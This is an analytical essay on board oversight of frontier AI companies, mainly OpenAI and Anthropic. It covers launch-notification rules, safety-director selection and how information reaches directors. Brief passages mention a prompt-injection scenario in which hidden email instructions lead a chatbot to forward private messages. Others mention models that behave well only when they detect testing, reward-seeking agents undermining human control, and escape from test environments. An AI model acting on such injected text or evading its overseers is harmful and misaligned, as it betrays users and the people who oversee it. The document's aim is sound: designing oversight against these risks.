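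This defence depends partly on what else managers were bringing to the directors. Leaving out ChatGPT would look deliberate if they had been raising trivial matters, but the witnesses described major ones. The board considered a deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested, and it approved Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Any company would take these to its board, because the first involved a conflict of interest and the second a huge sum. The launch of a free research preview involved neither, so OpenAI may have been using an ordinary company's idea of what a board needs to know.

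The argument for notifying the board is that an ordinary company's idea of which launches a board must hear about was wrong for OpenAI. Its board was responsible for making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and that mission includes how the public first meets the technology. ChatGPT let anyone with a browser talk directly to the model, which people had usually reached through other companies' software. At least one employee seems to have thought the launch was the board's concern, since they asked a director whether the board knew.

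Toner has also argued that the launch made other companies less careful. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that in the following months many companies, including Google, skipped internal safety procedures to release a similar product quickly. OpenAI's mission gives its board more reason than a normal board has to worry about whether competitors are being cautious. Her argument is weakened by the fact that hardly anyone could have predicted a race from a product expected to have 100,000 users. Even so, managers could have seen beforehand that notifying the directors would take only one email.

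Toner and McCauley also saw the silence as part of a pattern. Toner said, for instance, that Altman had not told the board he legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, in which OpenAI says he had no personal financial interest, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes. If her account is right, it is a strong reason not to trust him. But it does not help much in deciding which launches a board should hear about, because an honest chief executive who had the same view of what the board needed to know might also have said nothing about ChatGPT.

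People who argue about the launch often confuse three questions: whether the board should have approved it, whether Altman should have told the directors beforehand, and whether he should have told them soon afterwards.

Board approval is the hardest option to justify. The model was already in use, and a vote by part-time directors would probably have added little to what the staff knew. It would also have made the board partly responsible for a decision it was badly placed to make.

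Advance notice is a closer call, but the directors should have had it. OpenAI was opening a powerful model to the general public, which was a reason to tell them no matter how many people ended up using it. A few days' warning would have let the directors ask whether the safety staff, some of whom apparently did not know about the launch, were ready.

Failing to tell the board after the launch would be much harder to defend than failing to tell it beforehand. Within a week, OpenAI could count ChatGPT's users instead of forecasting them, and any earlier reason for thinking the product too small to mention no longer applied. The former directors described learning of ChatGPT from an employee and from social media, and none of them is reported to have mentioned a prompt account from Altman.

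### How much time a director has for each launch

A board could avoid such disputes by asking to hear about everything. The trouble with this is the amount of time directors have, which a simple formula makes clear:

time per launch = (hours a year × share spent on safety) ÷ launches a year

Suppose a director gives the company 250 hours a year, about five a week, and spends 40% of them, or 100 hours, on safety. The rest goes on finance, appointments, pay and other business that no director can ignore. If the company launches 100 products and features a year, the director has one hour of safety time for each. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows how the time per launch changes with different ones.

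| Hours a year | Share spent on safety | Launches a year | Time per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40% | 100 | 1 hour |
| 250 | 40% | 300 | 20 minutes |
| 500 | 40% | 100 | 2 hours |
| 500 | 80% | 300 | 1 hour 20 minutes |

The 500-hour rows correspond to about ten hours a week, which a director with another full-time job would struggle to keep up. Zilis offered OpenAI the same amount of time as an unpaid adviser in its early days, according to Local News Matters.

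A serious review of a launch takes much longer than an hour, because the director has to read the safety assessment, question the people who ran the tests and follow up on their answers. If that takes 12 hours, reviewing 100 launches would take 1,200 hours, nearly five times the 250 hours the director gives the company in total. Dividing the time equally would also be a mistake, because a new way to organise old chats would get as much attention as a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

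The director does much better if someone sorts the launches first. Suppose four of the 100 deserve 12 hours each and ten deserve two hours each. The director reads about the other 86 in quarterly reports, each taking two hours to read. The total is 48 + 20 + 8 = 76 hours, which leaves 24 for incidents and internal uses of models. The director will know very little about most of the year's launches, which is acceptable as long as they have been sorted properly.

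### A rule with three classes

A board can set a rule for sorting launches in advance, in its list of reserved matters. The rule below uses four triggers. A launch that meets several goes into the highest class that applies.

| Class | Triggers | What management must do |
|---|---|---|
| Board approves | A new dangerous capability, or an exception to safety policy | Wait for a vote by the board or its safety committee |
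| Board hears beforehand | Reliance on an untested safeguard, or a large change in who is exposed | Send a short notice about five working days ahead, then proceed unless the directors step in |
| Management decides | None of the four | Launch, and list it in a quarterly report |

A launch involves a new dangerous capability if the model crosses a danger threshold in the company's safety framework and the launch would make that capability available where it was not before. A launch should also count if the testers cannot rule this out. Otherwise a company could avoid the vote by running tests too weak to give a clear result.

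A safeguard is untested if the company is relying on it but nobody has seriously tried to defeat it under the conditions of the launch. For example, a filter may work well on typed questions but fail when people speak to the model. If the model already has a dangerous capability, the launch should move up to approval, because the safeguard may be all that stops a user from exploiting that capability.

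Exposure covers the people who can use a model and the people it can affect. It changes greatly when a company extends access from programmers to the general public, or from adults to children. It can also change without any new users, if a model that only answered questions becomes able to act on other people's computers.

Managers need an exception to policy when they want to skip, postpone or weaken a test or review that the company's safety rules require. If they could approve exceptions themselves, they could remove the other protections whenever a deadline was close. The board can let a risk officer grant trivial exceptions, such as allowing a report to be two days late, provided the officer lists them for the directors.

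If the directors do nothing, a launch that needs their approval has to wait, while one that needs only notice goes ahead. Requiring notice therefore causes little delay, but gives a director who sees a problem a chance to raise it. Neither requirement should delay an urgent fix. If waiting would increase the danger, managers should act and tell the directors the same day.

Five working days is a judgement call, and a company that launches quickly might prefer three. The exact length matters less than the board setting it before anyone has a particular product to defend.

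### Applying the rule

Under this rule, Altman would have had to tell the board about ChatGPT before it launched, because the launch opened the model to the general public, a large change in who is exposed. It does not seem to have involved a new dangerous capability, since GPT-3.5 was already available, and no witness is reported to have said that it needed an exception to policy. The directors would have received a short notice and could have asked questions, and ChatGPT might well still have launched on the same day.

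A feature that lets users sort their conversations into folders meets none of the triggers. Managers launch it, and it gets one line in the quarterly report.

Other features look routine but add new risks. Suppose the product team wants to let the chatbot read a user's email and send replies. A stranger could then send the user an email containing hidden instructions, and the model might follow them and forward the user's private messages. If nobody has properly tested the company's defences against this kind of attack, the board should hear about the feature before it launches, even though the model is unchanged.

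For a major release, the class depends on what the safety assessment finds. If the testers cannot rule out that a new model would give serious help with a cyberattack, the release needs the board's approval. Astra would be a clear case. OpenAI's SSC can already halt a release like this, but under the rule management could not proceed until the committee decided.

A new model that is cheaper than the old one and hardly more capable may not meet any of the triggers, but the board should still hear about it before launch. The finding that the model is no more dangerous is itself a judgement by the company's staff, and the directors may want to know how they reached it. Notifying the board is therefore a sensible minimum for every major release.

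A rule written only for products would do the most damage by missing internal deployments. For example, researchers might want a new model to design and run AI experiments by itself, with people checking only a summary of the results. The rule would not cover this model, because it has no customers and no launch date. But Christiano has named automated AI research as a reason he considers the risk of losing control of AI acute. He thinks it could make AI capabilities advance very rapidly, and that full automation could be several months to several years away.

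The rule should therefore cover any significant new use of a model, inside or outside the company. If testers cannot rule out that the research model crosses a danger threshold, the board must approve its use. If they can rule this out, but nobody has tested whether the monitoring would catch a model this capable misbehaving, the directors should at least hear about the use before it begins. Management would still decide whether to give another 50 engineers access to a coding assistant that their colleagues already use. Tests can need the same treatment as deployments, because the Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation.

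### How the rule can fail

The people who run a launch may badly misjudge how far it will spread. OpenAI's employees had good reason to guess well in their betting pool, but even the most optimistic guess was too low by at least a factor of ten. A trigger based on expected users would have missed ChatGPT. The exposure trigger should instead depend on who can get access, which managers know before a launch.

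Access is still an imperfect guide to how many people will use a product, since many products open to everyone attract almost nobody. A board can therefore add a check after the launch. Managers would write down how many users they expect and tell the directors within two days if the actual number passes, say, five times that forecast. With a forecast of 100,000 users for ChatGPT, the board would have received a report by early December 2022.

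Companies can also expand access in small steps. A model might go from 1,000 testers to 5,000, then to paying customers in one country, then to everyone. No single step looks large, so the board never hears about any of them. To prevent this, managers should compare each step with the level of access when the board was last notified, not with the step before.

The most serious weakness is that management classifies its own launches. The manager who decides whether a safeguard counts as "untested" may also be responsible for a product that is late. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). A company where that can happen could also misclassify a launch.

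Someone who does not run product development, such as a chief risk officer, should therefore sort the launches and put doubtful cases in the higher class. But cautious staff may send the board everything to avoid blame later, and the directors would be back to an hour per launch. If notices start to arrive every week, the board should check whether the triggers are too broad.

Outside assessors may be able to help. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. They would be well placed to tell directors whether a safeguard had been seriously tested. Directors would probably have to ask them separately to check how managers had classified each launch.

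They can also do some of this checking themselves. Each entry in the quarterly report should include a sentence on why the launch met none of the triggers. A safety director could pick five entries at random, ask the engineers involved what changed, and compare their answers with the stated reasons. This might take three hours a quarter. If any of the five belonged in a higher class, the director should ask someone independent of the product teams to review the rest.

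## Choosing a safety director and defining the post

A director who questions engineers about a launch has to know enough about AI to recognise a weak answer. Few board members know that much, and many of the people who do have worked for a developer or advise one. A company filling the post therefore has to trade expertise against independence. It then has to decide how much power, time and help the new director will have. OpenAI has faced all of these choices in rebuilding its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) more than once since 2024.

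### How OpenAI's committee changed

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Altman and five of OpenAI's technical leaders held six of the nine original seats. The other three members were outside directors. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman is a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. The committee knew OpenAI's models well, but at first all of its AI researchers reported to Altman.

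After the review, the committee recommended independent oversight of safety, and the board agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair of a committee whose other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman and the staff left the committee, so Kolter was now its only AI researcher. The committee would approve the company's safety framework, and company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Its members would also talk regularly to the safety and security teams.

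In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, and the two officials used that leverage to protect its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under the company's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the SSC stays at the nonprofit, its chair cannot be a director of the business, and the state gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. The agreements mainly made the committee's powers harder to take away. Kolter said the terms largely confirmed powers it already had, according to O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025).

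In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified about two formal requests for delay, which is some evidence against that view, though the public does not know which models he meant.

Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody else has joined or left, the committee now has five members.

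| Member | Joined | Main expertise | Role on the Group board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | Machine learning research | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Alignment and model evaluation | Observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Running a software company | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Cyber security | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Law | Director |

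### Which expertise to look for

Boards have good reason to consider candidates with any of four kinds of expertise. An alignment researcher helps most when tests cannot show whether a model is safe, for instance when the model may be behaving well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

A specialist in model evaluation can tell whether a test would have found a danger if there were one. A security expert knows how intruders steal a model and how a model might break out of its test environment. A lawyer can compare what managers propose with what the company has promised regulators, without depending on management's lawyers.

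No director covers all of this. When O'Brien asked what the committee might have to consider, Kolter mentioned AI agents leaking data after reading malicious text, the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. Together, the five members have all four kinds of expertise, but none is known for work in biology or mental health. The committee would have to get that knowledge from advisers. It has used advisers before. In 2024, OpenAI retained two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to support the committee's work.

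A company with room for only one expert should probably choose someone who understands model evaluation. Most safety questions reach directors as a report that a model passed or failed some tests, and a director who cannot judge the tests has to take the conclusion on trust. The board can easily buy legal advice by the hour, and it can hire an outside firm to attack the company's defences. The best argument for choosing an alignment researcher instead is that there may be no good tests for the worst dangers. OpenAI got both kinds of expertise when it appointed Christiano, who led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government.

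A safety director needs more than technical skill, because they have to persuade colleagues who lack it. A brilliant researcher who cannot explain a problem to a banker, or who avoids arguments with chief executives, would be a poor choice. Safety experts also compete for seats with people the company wants for other reasons. Two months before Christiano's appointment, OpenAI added two heads of financial companies to its board as it considered a stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

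### The directors Anthropic's trust has chosen

The outside trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the company's seven directors. They have no financial stake in Anthropic and select new trustees themselves, in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

So far they have not used this power to appoint an AI safety specialist. The trust's three appointees serving in October 2026 were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, attributed Hastings's appointment to his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had recently given $50 million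 to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. The gift suggests that he is interested in the subject, but it doesn't show that he could find a flaw in a safety test.

The trustees have similar backgrounds. Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined them in October 2026. According to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, he has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI, since models may answer the same question differently each time. This is probably the closest any of the four comes to model evaluation. Christiano, an alignment researcher, was among the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government.

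The more managers know about AI safety, the harder it is for directors without that knowledge to challenge them. This weakens an argument Anthropic could make, that its board needs people with other experience because its founders and managers already know a lot about AI safety.

The obvious fix was for the trust to appoint a safety expert to its fourth seat, which was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The appointment would also have given the trust its majority. With the seat empty, its three directors faced three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Dario, as chief executive, could break a tie.

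The trust's independence is limited because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trustees under the share structure planned for the company's stock market listing.

### How independent the director should be

The most useful test of independence is what a director would lose by stopping a release. If Altman and the five technical leaders on OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee had stopped one, they would have delayed their own product, and could have upset their colleagues and reduced the value of any shares they held. An outside director with a university job has much less to lose.

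Business ties can bring some of that pressure back. In September 2026, before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo was the only SSC member among the six. His company's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer, so a delay to a new model could affect his business. The critics do not present their list as complete, so directors who are not on it may still have conflicts.

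D'Angelo's experience may still be useful, because a customer can see how people use the models. He should at least step aside when the committee considers a model that Quora is waiting to offer. If that happened with most major releases, he would miss much of the committee's main work, and another director would be a better choice. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell what it requires of him.

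Christiano has a different kind of conflict, because he still works for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government. His recusals there prevent him from using public office to help OpenAI or harm its competitors, but they also deprive the government of his help with evaluations, one of his main areas of expertise.

The Foundation did not announce any matching recusals at OpenAI. If the SSC had to decide whether to give CAISI early access to a model, or how to respond to a critical CAISI report, Christiano would be judging how OpenAI should treat his other employer. He should leave those decisions to the other members, and he cannot share what he has learned in confidence about competitors' models. Neither restriction should stop him from doing most of the committee's work.

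His past at OpenAI is a smaller concern. He left in 2021, so he is unlikely to be protecting former colleagues' decisions, and knowing how the company works should help him ask better questions. The Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he still has a financial interest from his time there. It should disclose this, since even a small stake in such a valuable company could be worth a great deal.

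Independence also depends on willingness to disagree, and Christiano gave some evidence of that in his 9 September statement on joining. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

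He also wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular". Raj's article *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes this sentence, but a reader who saw only the headline would think Christiano had singled out the company. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, so his joining should not by itself reassure anyone.

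A candidate with no views on the main risk would probably not be an expert. Some managers may object that a director who arrives with strong public views has already made up his mind, but colleagues can allow for views they know about.

### One expert or several

When a committee has one expert, the other members may defer to that person. Managers then have to convince only one director, and the others may take the expert's silence as approval. If the expert misses a technical problem, nobody else is likely to notice it.

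OpenAI took this risk for two years, while Kolter was the SSC's only AI researcher. How much his colleagues relied on him is not public. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Managers may have respected the committee, or it may have asked only for things they could easily accept.

Two safety experts on a board are better than one because they can disagree in front of the other directors. When they read the same test results differently, a director who is a lawyer or a general can ask each of them what evidence would change their mind. This is easier than challenging a single expert whom no other director can contradict. The advantage of having only one expert is that everyone knows who should have caught a mistake.

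The two should have different backgrounds, or they may miss the same things. Kolter and Christiano are both machine learning researchers, but they seem to emphasize different risks. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns go well beyond existential risk, while Christiano's statement is almost entirely about losing control of AI. More than two or three experts would probably add little, and a committee also needs people who can tell when a technical argument conflicts with common sense.

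Deference can be a problem even with two experts. The chair can reduce it by asking the other members for written views before the experts speak. If a member's only reason for approving a release is that Kolter approves, the chair will find out before the vote.

### A vote or an observer's seat

At a company with a single board, the safety director should be a full voting member. An observer can warn the directors about a release but cannot vote against it, and the board may be free to stop inviting the observer.

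OpenAI's two boards make the choice less obvious. The agreements with the attorneys general keep the SSC's chair off the Group board, but he has a vote on the nonprofit's board and leads a committee with power over releases. He also has the right to attend every meeting of the Group board and its committees. He must receive whatever managers regularly send the Group's directors, and anything else they send those directors about safety and security.

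The argument for this arrangement is that the chair has only one loyalty. A Group director helps to set sales targets and may find it awkward to delay the product meant to meet them. The agreements limit this benefit because they already require Group directors to ignore shareholders' profits when they decide on safety and security. The drawback is that Kolter cannot vote on the Group board's decisions, many of which affect safety even though they do not look like safety decisions. If the board cuts the testing team's budget as part of a general savings plan, for example, he can only watch the vote.

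The agreements guarantee observation rights only to the chair, Kolter, so Christiano's seat as an observer appears to depend on the Foundation's decision. OpenAI should give Christiano the same rights in writing, which he would need most if Kolter were absent or the two disagreed.

Delaware and California worded the promise of a second Foundation-only director slightly differently. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version. The California Attorney General required "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, in which case an existing member would have to leave the Group board. It more likely means anyone on the nonprofit's board at the deadline, which would include Christiano.

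The other three SSC members sit on both boards, so directors of the business form a majority of the committee that oversees its safety. California responded with annual training for such directors on what they owe each board, so that they put the mission ahead of private interests. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, which would be more convincing if it came from the nonprofit's own lawyers. It may help a director who is confused about which role they are in, but it will do little for one who understands the conflict and feels pressure anyway. Giving Foundation-only directors a majority on the SSC would be a better remedy, and OpenAI could do this by appointing two more of them.

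### Time and staff

A safety director needs more time than most board members. For example, a company might have eight major releases a year, each taking the director 12 hours to review, and two serious incidents that take 40 hours each. The director might also attend 12 four-hour committee meetings and spend four eight-hour days talking to safety staff. Safety work alone would then take 96 + 80 + 48 + 32 = 256 hours a year.

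A director who spends 40% of their board time on safety would have to work 640 hours a year, or more than 12 a week, to give safety 256 hours. If the company excused them from most other board work, so that safety took 80% of their time, they would need only 320 hours, or about six a week. The company should therefore keep its safety director off the pay and audit committees. It should also ask candidates whether they could clear a whole week at short notice, because an incident may need much more than six hours of their time that week.

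OpenAI does not appear to have published how many hours it expects from SSC members. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company and Christiano has his government post, so none of them is likely to have much time to spare. A full-time safety director would know more, but would depend on the company for a living and might soon start to think like a manager. Whatever the hours, the company should pay a fixed cash fee, since shares or options would give the director a reason to want the next release to go ahead.

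Staff are a better way to make up for the director's limited time. Even two or three people could read test results in full, follow up on unanswered questions and tell the director which 20 pages of a 300-page report need attention. The committee should hire and dismiss these staff itself. Engineers borrowed from the company would know its systems better, but they would expect to return to the managers whose work they had criticised.

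OpenAI's nonprofit has a strong right to this kind of help because the California agreement requires the business to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so any lack of staff is partly that board's own choice.

The board may not see oversight as work that needs staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the business "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", according to Not For Private Gain. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien in 2025 that Kolter seemed a good choice. But his optimism depended partly on whether the committee could hire staff,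 and by September 2026 there was no public sign that it had.

### Keeping the director out of daily work

The more useful an expert is, the more often managers will ask for help. An engineer might ask a safety director how to design a test for deception, and the director might sketch one over lunch. Six months later, the committee has to decide whether that test was good enough to justify a release. The director now has a reason to defend the test, and the other members are less likely to hear about its flaws.

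The managers on the first SSC had this problem in its plainest form. An outside expert faces a subtler version. Christiano wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance in a critical moment". OpenAI would be foolish to refuse his expertise, but if he also helps design safeguards, he will be less able to judge them. He has already helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. His statement suggests that he can be critical of related methods, since he warns in it that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can may lead them to undermine human control.

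The director can reasonably decide what evidence would be convincing and leave managers to decide how to produce it. For example, the director can reject a test because it gave the model only one attempt at each task, and explain why that matters, but the company's evaluators should write the replacement. A director should also turn down paid consulting for the company and any role in approving routine safety work.

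Enforcing this so strictly that the director stops talking to engineers would be a mistake, because AI research moves quickly and someone who sees only finished board papers will soon be out of date. In some emergencies, only the director will know the answer. The director should then give it, and the committee should record the advice and ask its other expert to lead any later review of how well it worked.

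## Getting reliable information to the board

A safety director who stays out of daily work learns about most of the company from managers, or from papers that managers have approved. The director can safely leave launches to managers only if there is some way to check what they report. Otherwise, a manager could put a launch in the wrong class, or tell the board about a review that never happened.

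Three examples come from OpenAI, all from before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Toner later accused him of sometimes "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). A board would have needed a different check to catch each episode, though retellings often merge the three into a single story about skipped safety reviews.

### The Deployment Safety Board

All three episodes concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which was a review group that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, not a board of directors. In an update for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said that the DSB approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level. It did not decide which models to train.

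GPT-4 was the first model to need the DSB's approval, so the process was new during the first two episodes. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner said in her deposition that the group's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one. The story comes from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's account of Altman's dismissal, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and TBPN Digest (2025) both summarise.

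The reviewers presumably knew what they had approved, but it is less clear what Altman knew. He could have lied, misremembered or repeated a subordinate's mistake, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* includes no answer from him about this.

Toner's request would have exposed either a lie or an honest mistake, but it worked only because she thought to make it. Managers should have to attach the reviewers' written decision whenever they tell the board that something has passed a review. The written decision should identify the exact model version and any conditions, because an approval for one version may not cover the next.

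### The test in India

Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4, then unreleased, in India without the DSB's approval. TBPN Digest reports that Altman and Brockman did not mention the testing during a six-hour board meeting that followed. An independent director heard about it in a hallway conversation afterwards.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Altman's fault. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* criticises him for not telling the board. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's article, also claims that he "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. If Altman agreed to the test in advance, he helped to break the rule as well as failing to report the breach. Mowshowitz is a severe critic of Altman and offers no separate evidence for this claim. Neither account gives Altman's explanation for his silence.

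*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the episode among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Sam Altman.

The directors found out about India by luck. Asking for documents would not have helped, because nobody had told them anything about India that they could check. Someone needed to compare where GPT-4 was running with the DSB's approvals and report any mismatch to the directors. That comparison would have had to include Microsoft's systems, so OpenAI might have needed a contractual right to see Microsoft's deployment records.

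### The advice the lawyers had not given

The third episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, Altman told her that the legal department had excused the model from the DSB's review. Murati checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, who said he had given no such advice. Harrison Dupré reported that when a lawyer asked Murati in her deposition whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "no".

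This time, the false statement went to an executive, not to the board. The directors learned of it through Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. He had collected dozens of examples of what he considered dishonesty by Altman, and Mowshowitz says that screenshots from Murati's Slack account supported most of them. Sutskever testified in 2025 that second-hand knowledge is an invitation to investigate further, but he had not spoken about this claim to Kwon, a first-hand witness whom he or the board could have phoned.

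Murati's testimony is stronger than the evidence for the other two episodes, because she gave it under oath and had taken part in the conversation. She now runs a competing AI company, but she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

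Her testimony supports the charge that Altman misreported legal advice. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer contended at the trial that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review, but her testimony does not by itself show this. Mowshowitz thought a decision to skip it would have been "not crazy" and objected mainly to the false claim about the lawyers.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner when they attacked Altman's credibility during cross-examination. Public reports don't make clear what Altman says about his conversation with Murati. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers have vouched for his openness with the board after his return, but neither was a director when that conversation took place.

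An exemption from a safety review should count only if the lawyer responsible puts it in writing and sends a copy to the safety committee, a rule that would have caught the problem.

None of these checks required knowledge of machine learning. A banker could have asked for the approvals, compared two lists or called Kwon. Boards therefore need reliable channels of information whether or not they have a safety expert.

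### Briefings and written reports

A briefing by management is the easiest way for a board to get information. Managers know the business best, and directors can question them on the spot. But a briefing can leave out the most important fact, as happened at the six-hour meeting.

The board can also get unreliable information because different people hear different things. Murati complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". A director who hears only one version has no reason to doubt it. In another case, according to Mowshowitz, Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. Directors should pass messages to each other directly and ask for the engineer who ran a test to attend the briefing about it.

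Written reports are harder to adjust for each audience than spoken briefings. In December 2023, OpenAI said that its new Safety Advisory Group would review all safety reports and send them to the company's leaders and the board at the same time, according to ETV Bharat. This is useful because managers cannot hold a report back while they decide how to present it.

The report should come with the raw results, including the number of attempts, the failed runs and any disagreement among the testers. A director with only one evening to read them may miss a serious warning on page 240. Detailed results can also be dangerous if they leak. The committee's own staff can do most of the reading and keep the most sensitive material on the company's systems.

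Even a complete report covers only what someone tested, and reorganisations can interrupt the testing. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed. A safety director should not have to rely on newspapers to work out which version is right. They can ask who now produces each report, how many people do the work compared with six months ago, and whether any regular report has stopped arriving.

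### Private meetings and internal audit

A director who met safety staff without their managers might have learned of the India test sooner. The director should choose whom to meet and include some of the junior people who run the tests. The director could ask what staff wanted to test but could not, and which of their recommendations management rejected.

Four days of such meetings a year would take a significant share of a part-time director's hours. They can also irritate managers, who may feel that the director is going behind their backs. The board can help by announcing in advance that the meetings are routine, so that nobody takes an invitation as an accusation.

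Fear is a more serious problem. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, after Murati complained about Altman's management, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. If a chief technology officer can face such pressure, a junior evaluator will probably be careful about what they tell a director.

Information given in confidence is also hard to use. OpenAI's old board relied heavily on Murati and said little about why it had dismissed Altman, partly to protect her. It did not even tell her why when it asked her to become interim chief executive. She and most of the employees then turned against the directors. A director should therefore treat a private conversation as a lead and look for a document or another witness that the board can cite openly.

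An internal audit team could do much of that follow-up. Its members are employees who check whether the company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they audit. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that such a team could find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

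Schuett's proposal suits the India case particularly well. Auditors could take the records of where each model was running and look for a matching approval. They would have to start from those records, because a list of completed reviews would omit any launch that nobody had submitted for review.

Auditors would also need to check enough cases. Suppose 50 deployments in a year required a review and five of them skipped it. If the auditors picked ten of the 50 at random, they would have about a 31% chance of missing all five. If they picked 20, the chance would be about 7%. Checking that an approval exists takes only minutes, so they should do that for all 50 and use sampling only to judge the quality of the reviews, which takes longer.

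An internal audit team needs several full-time staff, and Schuett acknowledges that it adds friction. He also warns that senior managers can capture it and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practice. For example, an auditor from banking could confirm that OpenAI had tested a model for deception but fail to notice that the test was useless. The safety committee should have the final say on the head auditor's pay and dismissal, and the team should include people who have built or tested AI models.

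### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Outside evaluators bring skills the company may lack, and their careers do not depend on its managers. But the company has to share secrets with them and give up some of its engineers' time. The evaluators also depend on the company for access and may lose it.

METR (2026) was unusually open about these limits when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public account. METR said that OpenAI's review did not change the account's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on similar terms.

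A company's contract with an evaluator should let the evaluator send the full findings to the safety committee before management sees them, or at the same time. The company has good reasons to check a public report for secrets, but those reasons do not apply to a report for its own directors. The committee should also be able to speak to the evaluator without management present.

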